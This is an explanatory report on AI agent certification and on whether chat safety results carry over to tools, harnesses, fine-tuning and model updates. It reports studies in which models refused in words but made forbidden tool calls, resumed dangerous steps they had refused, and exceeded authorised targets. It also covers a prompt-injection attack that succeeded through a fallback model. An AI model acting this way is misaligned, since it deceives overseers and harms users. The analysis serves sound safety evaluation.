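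The certificate covers AI management, but its scope describes an "Information Security Management System" and mentions no AI system. The certifier may have reused the wording of a security certificate. A customer can't tell from the certificate which of the company's AI tools the auditors examined, though it is supposed to show this. The certificate is valid for three years, compared with one year for AIUC-1.

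ISO/IEC 42001 has outside supervision that AIUC-1 lacks. Accreditation bodies that don't own the standard examine its certifiers, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes a separate standard on the competence, consistency and impartiality those certifiers need. Schellman and UiPath rightly present the two certificates as complementary, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers the company and AIUC-1 covers a particular agent.

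### Levels of scrutiny

Companies certified under AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 differ mainly in which controls they have. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a scale that measures only how thoroughly outsiders have checked a company's safety claims. It is meant for developers of the most advanced AI models, whose claims are currently hard for outsiders to verify. Its four AI Assurance Levels differ in how long auditors work, how much confidential information they see, and how well their methods would hold up against a company that tried to deceive them.

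At the first of the four levels, auditors examine particular systems with limited time and access, much as the better outside testers do today. Higher levels give them more time and a deeper view of the whole company. At the fourth, they check continuously and rigorously enough to catch deliberate deception, which governments would need before they could rely on the audits in a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They treat the top two as longer-term aims.

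Under Common Criteria, a product with trivial claims can earn a high grade. The levels share this weakness unless someone also specifies what auditors must examine, because a company could have a narrow claim checked very deeply. The proposal partly addresses this by having auditors evaluate a company against relevant standards as well as its own claims. A buyer would still need to know both the level and what it covered.

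Assurance levels are already used for *content provenance*, the record of where a picture or video came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains a standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The record can show, for example, which camera took a photograph or that an AI system generated an image. Products that create these records can qualify at Assurance Level 1 or 2, depending on how well they protect the signing key and the software around it. In September 2025, Google announced that the camera app on its Pixel 10 phones had reached Level 2, the highest level so far.

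A Level 2 record is harder to forge than a Level 1 record, but it isn't evidence that the picture is truthful. Someone could stage a scene, or photograph a convincing fake on a screen, and the phone would sign the result correctly. Readers who see "Level 2" beside a news photograph could easily mistake it for a rating of the photograph's truthfulness.

### The EU's chapters and the Future of Life Institute's tiers

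The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is optional in a different sense, because it describes one way for developers of general-purpose models to meet their duties under the AI Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, so it works as a conditional requirement.

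A company can sign some chapters and not others. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the one on safety and security. The European Commission states this exception in its public list of signatories, so anyone who looks up xAI can see what is missing. A similar label would have helped buyers of HDMI 2.1 monitors. xAI still has the legal duties that the other two chapters address and must show by other means that it meets them, whereas an AIUC-1 vendor that declines an optional control has nothing further to prove.

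A company that signs the code promises to follow it, but no certifier checks this before the company is listed as a signatory. The safety chapter generally calls for qualified outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and can't find anyone suitable. The second exception is understandable while there are few qualified evaluators, but it means that a signatory's newest model may have had no outside tests.

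The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed tiers based on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre set them out in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). A system weak in all three properties would face no special requirements. A system strong in two would have to be registered before training. Before release, it would also need independent audits and a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk of major harm is below a set limit. Systems strong in all three would need official approval before training, and those above a certain amount of computing power would be banned until governments agree otherwise.

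The vendor can't choose its tier here, which removes much of the problem with optional parts. If a vendor gives a general-purpose chatbot tools and lets it act alone, the chatbot becomes more autonomous and may move up a tier, whether or not the vendor wants a new certificate. The difficulty is deciding when an agent's autonomy becomes "strong". A vendor near that boundary has an incentive to argue that its agent falls just below it.

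### Audits in Californian law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors. It doesn't require them to pass an audit or hold a certificate. A company that used no assessors would comply if it reported this accurately.

Two Californian bills from 2025 dealt with certifiers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The scope of a certificate would then matter far more, because a vendor could rely on the certificate in court as well as in its advertising. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. Such a register would address one of Zeltser's concerns, because someone other than a standard's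 owner would keep track of who audits against it.

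## Does a safe core tell us anything about an AI system's unchecked features?

When the shop switches on the code tool that its vendor left out of certification, the earlier test results still apply only if the tool doesn't change how the agent chats and handles refunds. Nobody can guarantee that for most AI agents, but several measurements from 2026 give a rough idea of how much can change.

### One model behind every feature

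One language model operates an agent's chat, payments and memory, even if the vendor's website presents them as separate features. Before each reply, the agent's software joins several pieces of text into one sequence, including the vendor's instructions, a description of each tool, notes from memory, any documents the agent has looked up and the customer's message. The model uses its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training, to turn the whole sequence into the next words or the next tool call. Markers show where each part of the sequence begins, but any part can still affect any part of the reply.

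A vendor can isolate the agent's code tool by running the code on a separate machine, much as a memory protection unit isolates a car's brakes from its trip counter. This protects the order database, but the tool's description and the results of the code still enter the text that the model works from, so the vendor can't assume that the tool won't interfere with the model's behaviour.

It is also hard to predict which part of the text will matter most. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes tests in which agents faced questions they couldn't answer from the documents their search tool returned. Three agents, one built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and two on Qwen models, declined to answer 24% of the time. An instruction in the prompt raised this to 32%, and a refusal from the search tool raised it to 84%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 instead declined more often after the instruction (17%)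 than after the tool's refusal (3%).

### From chat to tools

Researchers have mostly studied what happens when a model that refuses harmful requests in chat gets tools. In 2024, Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues gave an early warning with a web-browsing agent that used GPT-4o. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that the agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the requests, although it refused the same requests in chat.

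Cartagena and Teixeira then tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools in fields such as medicine and finance. All six sometimes refused a request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. One model replied that it had to follow data protection rules, yet still queried patient records. The researchers counted 219 such cases even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised. A shop that reviewed only the chat transcripts would think the agent had refused.

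Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the effect of showing a model a tool from the effect of ordering the model to use it. They gave eight openly available models the same harmful requests in several settings. In chat, they had another AI model judge whether the reply was a refusal. With tools, they checked whether the model called the ones needed to carry out the request.

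| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible, when told to reply in words | Refused when told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
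| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |

Every model refused less often once the tools were visible, even when the instructions asked for a reply in words. So a tool can affect an agent before anyone asks the agent to use it. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the requests and the two ways of judging a refusal. The tested models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the team turned off extended reasoning where possible.

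This study also comes closest to measuring how well a chat score predicts a tool score. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, but with tools one refused 9.6% of requests and the other 78.0%. The rank correlation between the first and last columns works out at about 0.24, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but a buyer choosing among these eight by chat score would have learned little about how they behave with tools.

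Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, took only the requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe tool call when the same model had tools. For five open models, the share ranged from 10% to 52%. Command R had the lowest share, partly because it used tools so little. It called a tool on only 11% of all harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on just 40% of harmless requests. A vendor that improved its use of tools might therefore make it less safe.

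### The same model in five science agents

The software around a model, which engineers call a *harness*, matters as well as the tools. It supplies the instructions, controls what the model sees and carries out the tool calls. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested four GPT models in five harnesses for scientific research. They sent each combination 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each, and counted a request as a failure if any of the three answers was harmful. The table shows the change in failure rate, in percentage points, from the same model without a harness.

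| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of the requests on its own and to 72% inside the DrugAgent harness. With STELLA, the rate didn't rise for any model. Each request accounts for two percentage points, so the smallest changes aren't meaningful. Lee and colleagues don't know which part of a harness causes the change, and a certifier would need to know that to clear a new harness without testing it.

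GPT-6-Luna's results look good, but when an automated attacker could keep trying, its failure rate rose from 2% without a harness to between 8% and 30% with one. Certification tests that used only direct requests would not have revealed this increase.

Agent tasks also run longer than most chats, so an agent that refuses a dangerous step has to keep refusing it. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) reports how often models first refused a dangerous step in a long task and later carried it out. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in at most 10% of the tasks where they had refused, compared with 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. A test that ends at the first refusal would count all of these failures as passes.

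### What does carry over

The core certificate still has some value. Six of the eight models in Rodríguez and colleagues' table refused more than 45% of harmful requests when told to use tools, and three refused more than two-thirds. The team also found that the models kept most of the information they needed to recognise harm. A simple measure of harmfulness, fitted to a model's internal activity in chat, ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 76% to 91% of the time when the model had tools, compared with 50% for guessing. Tool use seems to weaken the models' recognition of harmful requests less than it weakens the link between recognition and refusal.

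Careful design can recover much of the loss. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused no harmful tasks in a plain agent set-up. They refused over 90% once the agent could choose refusal as an action and had an explicit step for thinking about safety, and GPT-5 still completed 99% of harmless tasks. Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders to the instructions and measured unsafe calls on requests the model had refused in chat. The rate fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral.

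A developer's habits also carry over from one system to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports two tests of how often agents refuse harmful requests, run on four recent models without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. The models refused between 84% and 91% of malicious coding requests, and between 85% and 94% of malicious tasks on a computer's desktop. Someone who knew only that a model came from Anthropic could therefore have made a decent guess at its refusal rates. They couldn't have guessed how the models ranked, though, because Claude Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate on the coding test and the highest on the desktop test.

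Chat results from a careful vendor give the shop somewhat more reason to trust the code tool than no results would, but less reason than they give it to trust the chat feature. How much less varies so much between models that nobody can work it out from the chat score alone.

### Further training

Vendors often *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on examples from their own business. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that this can weaken a model's refusals even if the examples are harmless. A shop that fine-tuned an agent on old customer emails just to improve its tone could therefore end up with an agent that refuses fewer harmful requests.

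*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested the reverse, whether extra training in refusing carries over from text to tools. The team fine-tuned several models on written refusals. In three cases, the models then made fewer harmful tool calls without losing the useful behaviour the team checked. Other cases were inconclusive, and the team ran each only once. Before this training, about a third of the harmful calls came with a real refusal in the same reply, much like Cartagena and Teixeira's medical example.

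In the search experiment above, one agent, Search-R1, was trained with a reward for correct answers and none for "unknown". When the search tool refused, this agent still answered almost every time, and 94% of its answers were wrong. The reward is a likely cause, but the experiment did not include a copy of the agent without that training for comparison.

### Languages, images and updates

Anthropic tests harmful requests in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, but reports one combined figure. For Fable 5.1 without extra instructions, 94.67% of replies were harmless. If each language had an equal share of the requests, that average could mean a failure rate of 5.3% in every language, or 37% in one language and none in the other six. The second pattern is unlikely, but a shop that serves customers in Hindi needs the Hindi figure.

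*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) measured how often models failed to refuse harmful requests involving images. Adding tools raised the failure rate by 5.7 percentage points on average, and the rate rose for every model on every set of requests. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest failure rate without tools, went from 13.6% to 18.1%. The study tested the effect of adding tools to models that already accept images, so it doesn't show what happens when a vendor adds images to an agent certified only for text.

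A new version of a model can be better or worse than the last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a developer that designs a test around a known failure will probably also train against that failure. Among Anthropic's models, by contrast, the rate of harmless replies without extra instructions fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1.

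Vendors can see a new version number, but they may not see a change in the safeguards around a model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to make the model less useful for building rival advanced AI without telling users when it was doing so. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction. The revised safeguard visibly passes such requests to an older model, and Anthropic recorded the change in its documents. A laboratory that tested an agent on release day would have tested safeguards that had changed by the end of the week.

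### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A certificate that names a model but not its harness can be badly misleading. The non-profit ARC Prize tests AI reasoning with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The lower score comes from a standard harness that is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work.

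The two headline scores also used different amounts of reasoning. At the same "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, well above its best standard score. The 99.9% run was cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made the same point about GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many news stories, including one of its own, still mixed up the set-ups by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with clear labels.

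The scores measure skill at games, so they are not evidence that Astra behaves more dangerously in one harness than in the other. But they show that a test in a weak harness can greatly understate what a model can do. If a certifier concludes that an agent can't do a harmful task, the certificate should state how the agent handled memory during the test. A vendor that later improves the memory may make the agent capable of the task without changing the model.

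### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products. Fable 5.1 is for everyone and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted customers. In a test with all safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a working attack on an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic didn't publish comparable scores for Fable 5.1, because Fable's safeguards pass such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users get roughly that model's abilities.

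The instructions given to the model also matter. Anthropic tested the model through the API, which other companies' software uses, and on its own website, claude.ai, which adds safety instructions.

| Test | API, without added instructions | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Appropriate conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |
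| Appropriate conversations in child safety tests | 84% | 100% |
| Appropriate conversations in election tests | 90% | 88% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% |

On single harmful requests, the API failed about 11 times as often as the website. A vendor that builds a customer-service agent uses the API, so the left column applies unless the vendor writes its own safety instructions. In the election tests, any effect of safety instructions was within the margin of error. Neither column includes the further safeguards Anthropic applies in production.

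The safeguards can also interfere with each other. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. In one test of coding agents, a strong automated attacker succeeded in 57% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. Anthropic found that in every successful attack, the cybersecurity safeguard had flagged the request and Opus 4.8 had replied instead. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

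So a safeguard against one danger passed the work to a model more vulnerable to another danger. The comparison isn't quite fair to Opus 4.8, because it received the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, and those may have been harder. On a different benchmark the two models were about equally robust, each failing in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. Anthropic has a separate safeguard that looks for hidden instructions, and turning it on cut the 57% to 13%.

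This case gives no reason to discard tests of the shared weights. If Anthropic measures bias with all safeguards off, the result applies equally to both products in that state. Buyers need to know which state each test used, and Anthropic generally reports this. Readers can still misunderstand the names Fable and Mythos, which refer to different safeguards in most of the document but sometimes refer to the website and the API in the chapters on harmful requests.

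### Testing the agent the shop will use

The obvious remedy is to test the whole agent with the tools, instructions and safeguards it will have in use, as Lee and colleagues recommend. They also recommend testing the model on its own, so that developers can tell whether the model already had a weakness or the harness introduced it.

Cost is the main difficulty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a full test of one configuration costs £5,000 and the vendor changes its model every four weeks, or 13 times a year. Testing one configuration after every change would cost £65,000 a year, and testing all eight combinations of payments, memory and code would cost £520,000, which few small vendors could afford.

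The price of a full safety test is hard to find, but thorough tests of agents are clearly not cheap. Each ARC Prize run cost between $17,000 and $50,000 and produced a single score. Lee and colleagues ran their automated attacker only once per combination because repeating it would have taken too much computing power. One outside company spent about 74 hours on cybersecurity tests of Fable 5.1 alone.

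AIUC-1 requires testing at least every three months. Testing on a fixed schedule is cheaper but can leave some versions untested. If the model changes every four weeks and the laboratory tests it at the start of each quarter, customers use a tested version for only 10 weeks of the year. Quarterly tests still catch problems that persist across versions, and successive versions often behave alike.

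### Fixing the tools and limits

A vendor can reduce the number of tests by fixing the configuration. The certificate would then name one version of the model, the permitted tools and a limit on each tool. This makes the system less flexible and sometimes less safe. A vendor that had kept GPT-5.6 Sol to protect its certificate would have missed whatever improvement explains OpenAI's 48% and 0%. Owners of Windows 2000 faced the same choice when installing a security patch meant leaving the certified version. Developers also eventually retire old models, so a vendor can't keep one forever.

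Limits are more useful when ordinary software enforces them outside the model. Cartagena and Teixeira tried this with a program that checked each tool call. The models attempted forbidden calls just as often as before, but the program blocked them.

For the shop, the payment service itself could look up what the customer paid and reject any larger refund. That restores a narrow barrier of the kind car engineers use. The claim that the agent never refunds too much would then hold whichever model the vendor used, and a certifier could check it by examining a short program. The program would also have to count earlier refunds, or it would approve £60 twice on a £100 order. It can't control what the agent says, so the agent could still promise a customer £200 that the payment service would refuse to pay.

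### Retesting after listed changes

A certifier could list the changes that require a new test, rather than testing on a fixed schedule. Lee and colleagues list the underlying model, the system's instructions, its tools and the logic that connects them. Based on Fable 5.1, the list could also include the safeguards and the model that takes over when they trigger. It should include memory settings, because of ARC-AGI-3, and any new language.

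With a list that long, something on it will change almost every week, so the certifier needs a quick test to decide when to run the full one. Suppose an agent normally fails on 2% of harmful requests. After each change, the laboratory sends 50 requests and orders a full test if the agent fails on four or more. The quick test has a 99% chance of detecting a rise in the true failure rate to 20%, but only a 14% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. About 2% of harmless changes also trigger a full test.

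That would have caught the worst cases in Lee and colleagues' table, but it would probably have missed a change like the one from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A run of small declines could also add up unnoticed, so the laboratory should compare each result with the last full test as well as with the previous week's version. It also needs new requests each time.

The certifier also has to hear about the change. The agent's vendor may not know when the model's developer adjusts a safeguard, as the first days of Fable 5 showed. Contracts could require developers to give notice, but a small vendor has little power to demand it.

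### Suspending the certificate

The strictest remedy is to withdraw the certificate whenever someone switches on an unchecked feature. This needs no laboratory, because the agent's own software could change the certificate's status when the shop turns on the code tool, much as a FIPS 140-3 module must indicate when a service uses an approved method. The status should change when the tool is switched on rather than when the agent first uses it, because Rodríguez and colleagues found that models behaved differently as soon as they could see a tool.

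The rule would penalize owners for using harmless features. Lee and colleagues found several harnesses that left refusals unchanged or slightly improved them. A shop that lost its certificate over one of those would gain nothing and might breach a contract or an insurance policy that requires a certified agent. Owners who expect this will look for ways to hide the feature, or leave it off when it would have helped them.

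A milder version would suspend the certificate only for the functions that the new feature could plausibly affect. For an AI agent, that usually means every function except limits that software outside the model enforces. The shop's refund ceiling could stay certified while the certificate for chat showed "last tested without the code tool". The vendor might then have two weeks to run the quick test before the suspended certificate was withdrawn.
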